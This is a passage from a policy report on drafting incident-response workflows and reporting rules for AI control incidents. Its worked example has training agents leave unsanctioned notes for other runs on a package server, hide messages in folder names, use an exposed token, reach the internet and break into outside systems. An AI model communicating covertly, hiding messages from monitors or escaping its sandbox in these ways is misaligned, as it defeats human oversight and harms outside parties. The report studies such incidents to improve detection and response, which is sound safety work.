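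The same note belongs to several classes, from narrow to broad:

- a request for a protein database file on the package server
- any message from one agent to another on that server
- any unsanctioned communication between separate runs
- any use of a tool for a purpose its designers did not intend
- any uninstructed action

The workflow can reasonably cover the broadest class of incidents for which the same first-hour actions make sense. For communication between runs, staff would find the channel, close it and check who had read the messages. "Unintended use of a tool" is too broad because it would include both an agent that attacks a server and an agent that saves its shopping list in a calendar, which need different checklists.

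The note also belongs to another class of incident, in which agents persist with tasks they cannot complete. Four days earlier, another agent had received a spreadsheet task with links it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package server, failed, and left a stray file behind. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. A rule that alerted the task's maintainers whenever an agent kept working without something it needed might have prevented more trouble than a rule about messages. A team can write both rules, since they would have different owners, but this example covers only the rule about messages.

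Official categories would not have helped much with this choice. NSA (2026) gives three examples of the harm or disruption that control incidents can cause: unsanctioned network activity, data exfiltration and system compromise. On 12 May the agent used a server it was allowed to use, with a login it had been given, and did not take data or break into anything. "Unsanctioned network activity" would have fitted by 26 May, when agents were reaching the internet. A drafter who starts from kinds of damage will tend to recognise an event later than one who starts from the system's original design.

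### Writing the case definition

For unsanctioned communication between runs, the three grades could be:

- **Suspected:** an agent has written something that seems meant for another agent, in a place that other runs can read.
- **Probable:** the agent's reasoning also shows that it wanted another run to read the message, or another run has opened it.
- **Confirmed:** another run has answered the message or used what it contained, and nobody had approved the channel.

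The agent's reasoning would have made the note of 12 May a probable case immediately. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own, which would have made it a confirmed case even if no one knew why the agents were doing it.

The definition also needs exclusions. OpenAI says in its technical report that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic", and many useful tasks involve several agents working together. An agent may also leave notes for itself. The definition therefore depends mostly on the word "unsanctioned", which staff can apply only if somebody keeps a list of approved channels. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends limiting agents' communication to "intended channels", which requires the same list.

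### Severity levels and the right to stop

With the case definition in place, each level can combine a grade with what the agents have managed to do.

| Level | Condition | Who must know, and when | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Suspected case that nobody has examined | The owner, by the end of the next working day | Read the transcript |
| 1 | Probable case | The owner and the research lead, within four hours | Close the channel |
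| 2 | Confirmed case | The heads of security and research, within one hour | Pause the affected runs |
| 3 | Any grade, if agents have also reached the internet or another system without permission, or affected an outsider | The same people and an executive, at once | Pause every run in that environment and warn any outsiders |

The note would have been at level 1 on 12 May, level 2 on 13 May and level 3 by 26 May. The levels fit these events neatly largely because they were written with hindsight, especially the wording of level 3. The time limits are guesses, and a team would need to adjust them after a few alerts.

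The owner should be a named person with a named deputy. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is a starting point for deciding who has the right to stop a model. It was published by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that works under the standards body OASIS Open. The framework includes a chart of who does the work, who is accountable for it, who is consulted and who is only informed. For example, an engineer takes a model offline, an "incident commander" is accountable for it, and the legal team is consulted.

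Consulting lawyers makes sense before a company withdraws a product its customers rely on. Consulting them before pausing a training run at three in the morning could delay the pause by hours, even though staff can undo it the next day. It would be better to let whoever is on call order a reversible pause alone and tell the lawyers afterwards. The Coalition allows for this change, since it says organisations should adapt the chart.

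Restarting a project, unlike pausing it, should require an executive's approval. Johnson reports that the federal agencies want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. But if an executive had to approve every pause, junior staff would again hesitate to call one. Approval is more useful at the restart, when the only time pressure is to get back to work.

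A short rehearsal can show whether on-call staff believe they have the right to pause a run without first asking a manager. Brennen's organisation, In-Q-Tel (2026), runs a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. A developer could use the same format with the note and see whether anyone pauses the run without asking.

### The first hour

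The engineer who finds the note would do five things:

1. Copy the note, the transcript and the logs, and stop the checkpoint from being deleted.
2. Search the server for similar files. On 12 May this would probably have turned up the stray file from 8 May.
3. Turn off agents' ability to write to the server, but leave downloads working.
4. Check whether any other run has opened the note, and list the runs that need the same missing file.
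5. Call the owner with the facts and the grade.

Turning off writes to the server probably would not have disrupted much, because the server was there to supply agents with software. But the engineer could only have done it within the hour if somebody had already found out how. Otherwise, the engineer would have had to pause the whole experiment.

Nobody should answer the note. An answer would show the agents that the channel works, and if it helped one finish its task, training could reinforce the habit of asking.

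On 13 May, an agent from the same training experiment needed the same protein file and searched for it using a Hugging Face login token that somebody had accidentally exposed on the internet. No rule about messages would have flagged this, but an engineer working through the fourth step's list of runs that lacked the file might well have found it the same week.

### Restarting, and retiring the rule

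For this event, the owner could require four things before the experiment resumes: agents can no longer write to the server, or a monitor covers everything they write; someone has repaired or removed the task; someone has searched earlier alerts about the same server; and a trial batch has run without any new notes.

By the rule of three, the owner needs about 300 trial runs without a note to be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a hundred would leave one.

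The rule should have a review date, perhaps 90 days away, when its owner has to keep, change or delete it, because old rules produce alerts that people learn to ignore. But a lack of new cases is a poor reason to delete a rule. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server and wiped the message board, a reviewer could have deleted a rule about messages there. Two days later, agents were leaving messages on it again. It is safer to delete a rule only when the behaviour has become impossible and a search has not found it anywhere else.

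### A narrow rule and a broad one

The engineer could turn all this into a rule about the package server or one about every channel between runs.

| | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A message for another run, written to the package server | A message or shared file that passes between separate runs through any unapproved channel |
| How staff detect it | Scan new text files on the server | Monitor agents' reasoning and actions, and search every shared place they can write to |
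| What to exclude | Descriptions and build records that belong to software packages | Approved channels, and teams of agents assigned to work together |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for the server | The on-call lead for model safety |
| Action on a suspected case | Close the server to writing, then read the transcript | Read the transcript |
| Time to put in place | Perhaps a day | Weeks, since somebody has to list the channels |
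| Review | After 30 days | After 90 days |

The next table tries both versions on later warnings, including two events at other organisations.

| Event | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May: more agents find notes and add their own | Catches it | Catches it |
| 13 May: an agent uses an exposed login token | Misses it | Misses it |
| 26 May: agents reach the internet, partly with information from the notes | Catches the notes only | Catches the notes only |
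| 26 May: agents in unrelated work set up a small relay on Hugging Face to reach other sites | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| 27 June: responders trace a network scan to agents using the server | Catches the messages weeks earlier | Catches the messages weeks earlier |
| 8 July: agents hide messages in folder names | Misses it if the scan reads only files | Catches it if monitors read the agents' reasoning |
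| 18 July: an Anthropic model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Misses it | Misses it |
| July: an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests leaves public offers to collaborate | Misses it | Catches it |

The narrow version would have flagged the notes from the first day, and a team that acted on them in May might have avoided the rest. But its successes in May and June count as only one, because they all involve the same message board. On 8 July a change of format could defeat it, much as an attacker can defeat a rule at the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain by switching servers.

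The UK case is the fairest test of the broad version, because it happened at another organisation and mostly involved another company's model. But a single case is a weak test, and the author knew about it before writing the rule. Someone who didn't know about it might have chosen a different class, such as requests for missing data. That class would have missed the folder names on some days and all the UK messages.

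Neither version would have helped without the action attached to it. OpenAI's responders had already found the message board on 27 June when they advised that the run could continue.

### The cost of false alarms

OpenAI has not said how often its agents write harmless files to shared places, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer starts 20,000 runs a day, and one in 2,000 harmlessly writes readable text to the package server. The narrow rule would then raise 10 false alarms a day, which would take 50 minutes to review at five minutes each.

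The broad rule covers caches, shared code, logs and outside websites. If one run in 100 does something harmless that looks like a message, the rule produces 200 false alarms a day, which take about 17 hours to read. Two people could barely keep up, and they would probably be reading carelessly by the end of the first week.

Pausing makes the difference much larger. If each of the 200 alerts pauses one run for an hour, the developer loses 200 run-hours a day, which few researchers will notice. If each alert pauses a whole experiment of 500 runs, the loss is 100,000 run-hours, equal to delaying every run by five hours, and managers would switch the rule off within days.

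A language model could do the first reading. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms, people would have only 10 a day left to read. But if it also dismissed one real message in five, there would have been a 20% chance that no person saw the note of 12 May. Later notes would have offered more chances to catch the behaviour, although a model that misreads one note may misread others with similar wording. Johnson notes that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test.

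The two versions of the rule therefore seem to work best together. An alert under the narrow rule is likely enough to be real that it can close the server automatically. An alert under the broad rule should only prompt someone to read a transcript, and that person can then pause the run. A developer can replace the invented numbers with real ones by running both versions on a month of old logs before switching either on.

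### What can be written before anyone knows the cause

Much of the workflow does not depend on why the agent left the note. The engineer can save the evidence, call the owner, close the server and pause the run without explaining the note. Warning an outsider doesn't require an explanation either, because the outsider mainly needs to know what happened to their own systems. A developer could write these parts before it has seen any anomaly.

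Diagnosis and repair depend on the cause. If the missing file prompted the note, supplying the file may be enough for that task. If training has been rewarding agents for finding help wherever they can, the team may have to change the training or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Investigators may need weeks to tell these causes apart, as they did with Mythos 5.

Once a team knows the cause, it can repair it and resume work. It can also resume work before then behind stronger barriers, provided it accepts that the agents may keep trying, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

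The class, case definition and triggers, which form the middle of the workflow, come from the single event. They are the parts most likely to be wrong, so they need a review date more than the telephone list does.

### The ten key practices

The October document from NIST, NSA and CISA covers the whole cycle, and most steps of the drafting method have a counterpart in it.

| Stage | Practice | Related drafting step |
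|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | First-hour actions |
| Prepare | 2. Build the readiness of the organisation and its staff | Severity levels, owner |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Triggers |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Triggers |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Recording and preserving |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Right to stop, first-hour actions |
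| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | Conditions for resuming |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | First-hour actions |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Triggers |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | None |

Several recommendations under the first practice would have made the note unlikely or harmless. The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access their tasks require, to discard infrastructure after one use, and to map places where agents could leave things behind. If each run had used a fresh server, no later agent would have read the message. The agencies also tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to state each task's limits clearly in its instructions.

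The second practice covers clear indicators, criteria, severity scores, drills, a channel for outsiders' reports, and independent auditors and evaluators. The agencies have no severity scale of their own yet, but they say some of the practices may apply only at certain severities. A developer therefore has to invent a scale before it knows which practices apply to an event. Two developers could report the same event at different levels, which would make their reports hard for a government office to compare.

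The two sources also differ slightly on what counts as a control incident. NSA's press statement describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, while the joint document includes events that affect no outside party. The note of 12 May could arguably qualify under the document but not the press statement, so a drafter should work from the document.

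When an incident involves more than one organisation, it isn't settled who is responsible. NIST lists coordination between developers, deployers and users as unfinished work. If a customer's agent starts leaving notes for other customers' agents, the customer can stop its own agent, but the developer may be the only one who can see the pattern across customers.

### What an affected outsider needs

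Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies give outsiders some attention in the reporting channel and the eighth practice, but they write primarily for organisations that train or evaluate agents. A small company that finds someone else's agent on its server has different questions, starting with whose agent it is.

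A developer can prepare for those questions by writing the warning in advance and leaving blanks for the details. The outsider would need to know:

- which of its systems the agent touched, and between what times
- which accounts, addresses or file names to look for in its own logs
- which passwords or tokens to cancel
- whether the agent has stopped
- whom to call, at any hour

The developer does not need to explain the agent's behaviour in this message. Before OpenAI understood the whole event, it knew which credentials Hugging Face should cancel. The Coalition for Secure AI wants each playbook to include approved message templates for people inside and outside the organisation.

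The same contact sheet should include a government phone number. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. Until that process is running, a developer should find out which official will take its call.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

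The coalition divides each playbook into six parts: the type of incident, how to detect it, how to judge its severity, how to contain it, how to remove the cause and recover, and what to tell people. This format suits the finished rule, and the worked example would fit it easily. The six parts do not include a review date, although the coalition tells teams to update playbooks after each incident.

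The framework gives less help with classifying a strange event as a type of incident. All six of its sample playbooks cover attacks, such as poisoned training data or hidden instructions in a document. Its general list of incidents includes "unexpected/harmful outputs", but a responder starting from one strange event would have no sample playbook to copy. For severity, it lists factors to consider, without thresholds: how bad the event is, how far it could spread, what regulators may require and who is affected.

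Even an incomplete framework can save a lot of work. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026) writes that few organisations have updated their playbooks for AI incidents and recommends the coalition's document as a resource. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness, but playbooks did not appear among the ten most important priorities. The two rankings are compatible if playbooks are a cheap improvement that cannot replace secure systems.

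### Seeing and controlling

The Japanese AI Safety Institute takes a more conceptual approach. Its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) judges an organisation's readiness by observability (how far staff can follow a system's decisions, internal state and data in real time) and controllability (how far they can limit the effects of what it does).

| | Staff can control the system | Staff cannot control it |
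|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe the system** | The ideal, with fast and local containment | They recognise the anomaly but cannot intervene |
| **Staff cannot observe it** | They cannot find the cause, so they stop too much | An unmanaged situation, the most dangerous |

The lower left box fairly describes Anthropic's position when it suspended internet access in October. The institute expects poor visibility to keep causing such excessive shutdowns. It also warns that staff may not recognise an AI incident when it happens, because such incidents often first appear as ordinary security alerts, as one did at OpenAI on 27 June.

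That June decision also shows that the grid doesn't cover when to intervene. The responders were fairly close to the ideal box, since they could see the message board and could have stopped the run, but they did not stop it. An organisation can have monitors and off switches and still need a rule for when somebody must use them. The institute leaves detailed guides and procedures to later publications.

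### Plans for a loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers the most extreme cases to plan for, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For the extremely costly cases, the paper distinguishes two kinds of response.

Accidental losses of control, such as when many agents interact too fast for people to follow, call for circuit breakers. These are automatic stops that are prepared in advance and easy to reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. Adversarial losses, in which a system deliberately works against human control, call for a planned series of escalating measures, because the system may adapt to each one. Both kinds of response have three classes of severity, from isolating particular systems, through emergency shutdowns of networks and computing, to shutting down power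 supplies or cutting links between countries.

The note of 12 May was far below this scale. If anything, agents that begin to coordinate without a plan resemble the accidental kind. By late June, when agents were creating their own administrator accounts, a responder might reasonably have wondered whether this was the adversarial kind. Responders need some idea of the cause to choose between the two, and they seldom have one on the first day. An automatic pause is a suitable first response to both, provided that people then check whether it worked.

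Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing a threat from neutralising it, and warns that staff who relax containment without neutralising the threat recreate the original conditions. The restart on 7 July is a small example. The paper does not cover how a developer would detect or verify such an event.

It does expose a gap in the severity table above, which stops at level 3 and assumes that staff can still pause the runs. A developer needs a level 4 for when staff try to pause the runs and the agents keep working. The default action would be to cut the network connection or the power by hand, and the phone number listed beside it would be for a government contact.

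## Who has to report an anomaly, and what discourages them?

A workflow like this does nothing until somebody reports the first odd event. In the worked example, an engineer found the note on the package server and opened a ticket the same day. A real engineer might have kept quiet, because the report could pause a training run that colleagues had waited weeks for, and the note might just be left over from somebody's test script. If one odd file in fifty matters, an engineer who reports all fifty will be wrong 49 times in front of the same colleagues, while most of the benefit of the one good report goes to other people.

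Laws on AI incidents mostly put the duty to report on companies, so they don't help much when an individual is deciding whether to report an anomaly. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim review research on other industries and list fear of identification as a primary reason individuals don't report. People worry about reprisals and their reputations, even when reports are anonymous. This fear also discourages reports to a company's internal system if the law will later make the company pass them on with names attached. A badly designed legal duty could therefore leave a developer knowing less about its own agents.

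A developer can make reporting easier by letting engineers file "this looked odd" in two minutes, under the "unchecked" grade, without claiming that it is serious. The triage team can leave the engineer's name off whatever it sends to managers. Managers could also publish the monthly number of false alarms, so that new employees see that most reports come to nothing and that nobody minds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to offer staff an anonymous internal channel, but that channel is for serious dangers to the public and breaches of the law, so a stray text file would probably not qualify.

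### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were free to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

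The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the running of what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA has no power over pilots or airlines. The system works roughly as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened and gives a name and telephone number on a separate strip.
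2. NASA's analysts read the report and may ring the reporter with questions.
3. They remove the identifying details and send back the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of the report.
4. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and add many of the reports to a public database.

The strip also gives the reporter limited immunity. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence, as long as the breach was inadvertent, the reporter filed within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation, and the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

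The system had received more than two million reports by 2023 and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. Because people choose whether to report, these reports can't be used to calculate accident rates, and the number of reports about one kind of error shows only the minimum number of times it happened. Immunity also encourages some reports more than others. A pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude has a strong reason to file if they suspect a controller noticed, but much less reason if no radar caught the mistake. A rise in reports may therefore reflect more errors, or only more people who fear that someone saw their mistake.

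Combining several reporting channels means fewer incidents are missed. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

Attempts to copy ASRS have gone less well. The US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers might be just as hard to recruit, since they compete fiercely and guard the technical details an investigator would need.

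The FAA's immunity protects a pilot's licence, but an AI engineer has no licence to lose and probably worries more about a manager than a regulator. The engineer's employer worries about lawsuits, which ASRS was not designed to protect airlines from. Copying aviation's promise of immunity would therefore not address much of what keeps AI developers from reporting. It seems more useful to copy ASRS's separate operator, its analysts who call reporters back, and its quick confirmation that someone has read the report.

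### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven design choices. The last column below lists those choices for ASRS.

| Design choice | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
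| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
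| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Information sharing |

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely pursue learning and accountability together, because the two goals favour opposite choices. People report their own mistakes more freely to a body that can't punish them, but a regulator that wants to hold a company responsible needs compulsory reports that name it. They suggest that a government that wants both may need two systems.

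Accountability also has measurable benefits. One study found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% when American states made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general. But companies also exploit loose wording. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report them even when the thief also took the decryption key. After states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%.

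The think tank GovAI has proposals for AI that combine compulsory reports with some protection for those who make them. In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended that governments:

- extend compulsory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
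- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source
- specify what data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly
- make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry

Better tracing would have helped the Philadelphia police, who could not tell where their false tip came from. Mandatory reporting of near misses is harder to arrange. Near misses provide most of the available evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. But a duty to report every suspected case would overwhelm whoever receives the reports. The hypothetical narrow rule in the last section produced ten false alarms a day, or about 3,650 a year from one rule at one company.

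A workable compromise might require companies to report confirmed control failures, whether or not anyone was harmed, and let them report suspected failures through a voluntary channel. Wei and Heim observe that near-miss systems are usually voluntary, and that researchers agree these systems should not punish people who report themselves. Compulsory reporting would therefore depend heavily on GovAI's safe harbours.

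### The state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three laws oblige frontier developers, which train the largest models, to report a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that they define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

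- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
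- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only deception can trigger a report before anyone has been harmed, and only if all its conditions are met together. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), an earlier version of New York's bill tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage.

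Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived anyone, or what the event implies about catastrophic risk, until somebody investigates. A report is supposed to prompt that investigation, which took weeks for Mythos 5. A company's lawyer could therefore reasonably conclude, for weeks after an event, that nothing reportable had happened.

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event could change what the government and public understand about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking, and failures of safety or security measures would all qualify. That test would suit a single anomaly much better, since on the first day people often know only that something unexpected happened and a control failed. It is also vaguer, so they want a regulator with the power to refine it.

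California's reports are short. A developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Officials then have to decide which reports need attention first. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, includes this triage among the design choices California faces as it implements the law.

### The European rules

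The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 sets the duty to report these incidents for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 55 sets it for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice gives companies that sign it a more detailed way to meet the Article 55 duty.

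| Rule | What triggers a report | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | 72 hours | The state's new AI office, DIGIT |
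| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Yes, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some providers |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a powerful general-purpose model | The same | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
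| EU code of practice | The same, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The same, though a serious breach can be enough | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same |

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) traces the split in Article 73 to the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law that lets a defined class of providers report directly to the AI Office, with the same deadlines. The Omnibus also postponed most duties for high-risk systems until late 2027 or later, so Article 73 has had little practical effect so far.

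The European rules handle uncertainty better than the American ones in that they let a developer report an event before knowing the cause. Article 73 lets a company send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Under the code of practice, a company updates its initial report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then sends a final one within 60 days.

### Models used only inside a company

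Most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests or internal work, so it matters whether a law covers unreleased models.

The three state laws define incidents to include those involving unreleased models, but an internal model still has to cause the specified harm or meet every condition for deception. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it may well exclude a small model such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the police. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents. They would look at how much autonomy a system has, which tools it can use and where it operates. They also want reports from companies further down the supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model may never see what other people's agents do with it.

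Europe's rules are weaker for AI that hasn't been released. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers systems that are on the market or in service, and the Act exempts research and testing before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Article 55 also applies only once a model is on the market, and the main model in that attack was an internal one that was never put on the market. The duty might still have applied through GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if it was on the European market.

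OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. Fischer and Presta add that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all, since the attack did not obviously cause any of the listed harms. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold, and Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far clearly has.

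### Telling the US government

No federal law clearly requires a developer to report an agent that breaks out of a test, but developers can use voluntary channels. Hoefer explains that the October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA set up ways to share information with the three agencies about control incidents and near-misses. These channels are broader than any of the statutes because they cover internal models and events that harmed nobody.

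The White House's Super Intelligence Force is preparing a separate process. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. That started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, in which the task force is supposed to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of the reporting system, is meant to build it to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

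The task force's leaders have nonetheless told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate repairs. Their power to enforce this is uncertain. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but its members have other powers. Michael said in an interview that the government could use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

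This seems like a poor way to collect early warnings. The task force wants candid reports of events that may turn out to be trivial, but the official who will receive them has talked about punishing companies. The FAA had a similar problem before NASA took over collecting reports. A company unsure about a small anomaly would probably prefer to tell NIST, which doesn't regulate AI developers, although NIST might share the report with its partner agencies.

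As of 30 November, Fischer and Presta still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report. Companies have started to write their own rules. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026).

Developers can also report to each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement, made through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement could do what United's warning did not in 1974, and tell one company what has just gone wrong at another. But the institute found it unclear exactly how companies use the agreement, and an agent filing a stray visa application doesn't obviously count as a vulnerability, a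 threat or a dangerous capability.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants governments to keep such sharing separate from formal incident reporting. In slides for NIST's May workshop, it warned against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Its members would have to do the reporting, so they have a stake in these rules. The warning about accidental duties is still sound, because an engineer who thinks that messages to a colleague at another company might start a legal process will stop sending them. The warning about deadlines is less persuasive, because a company can send a short notice first and its analysis later.

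After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

### When a report becomes evidence

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew by then and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. In the worked example, the ticket of 12 May would help another developer look for messages on its own servers. After a July break-in, it would also help the victim's lawyers argue that the developer had two months' warning.

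Developers' legal risk is hard to judge. The main federal law against hacking requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta think this leaves nobody clearly responsible when an agent acts on its own. But a victim can sue for negligence, and state officials have other powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and 15 states told the company to preserve its documents.

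Fear of liability may discourage reporting even if few lawsuits succeed. In one survey of healthcare workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured stated intentions, though, and doctors have their own reasons to want protection. Companies that fear litigation may also deliberately keep fewer records, which would be worse than not reporting, because investigators could not reconstruct the event even if the company later decided to report it. GovAI's proposal to specify what data developers must preserve would help, and a developer's own protocol can require staff to save the logs before anyone consults a lawyer.

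The usual remedy is to protect the report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection, or credit with regulators for good faith, for companies that disclose near misses. Near misses are the easiest place to begin because nobody has been harmed, so the protection takes no compensation away from a victim. Protection could do harm if it covered the underlying conduct as well as the report. A developer might then report a weak sandbox every month, repair nothing, and cite its reports in its defense when an agent escaped. A narrower rule would stop plaintiffs from using the report itself but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. The protection could also lapse if the company did not make the repairs it promised.

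Confidential channels are also useful because a report may describe a security hole that other companies have not closed yet, or reveal details of a model that competitors would like to have. California has accepted part of this argument. It exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without names.

Summaries of that kind may not hide which company was involved. ASRS can hide who wrote a report by removing details, because thousands of pilots could have written it, but only a handful of companies train the largest AI models. Anyone who had followed the news in July would have recognized OpenAI from the summary "A developer's agent broke into a platform that hosts AI models."

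One reason to make incidents public is that most people with the relevant expertise work outside government. Arnold and Llerena observe that academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies began to analyse the Hugging Face attack within days of its disclosure, and raised questions about the sandbox and the agents' instructions that officials would also need answered. Publicity also puts pressure on companies that would otherwise say nothing. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public only after nearly two months, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

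The argument for keeping reports secret is strongest for suspected cases and near misses, where a company has little reason to volunteer anything and the public would learn little from a single report. It is weaker once an agent has broken into someone else's system, because the victim already knows part of the story, other possible victims need to check their own logs, and the company has a much stronger motive to leave things out. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has a similar limit, since pilots cannot use it to avoid a penalty for an accident.

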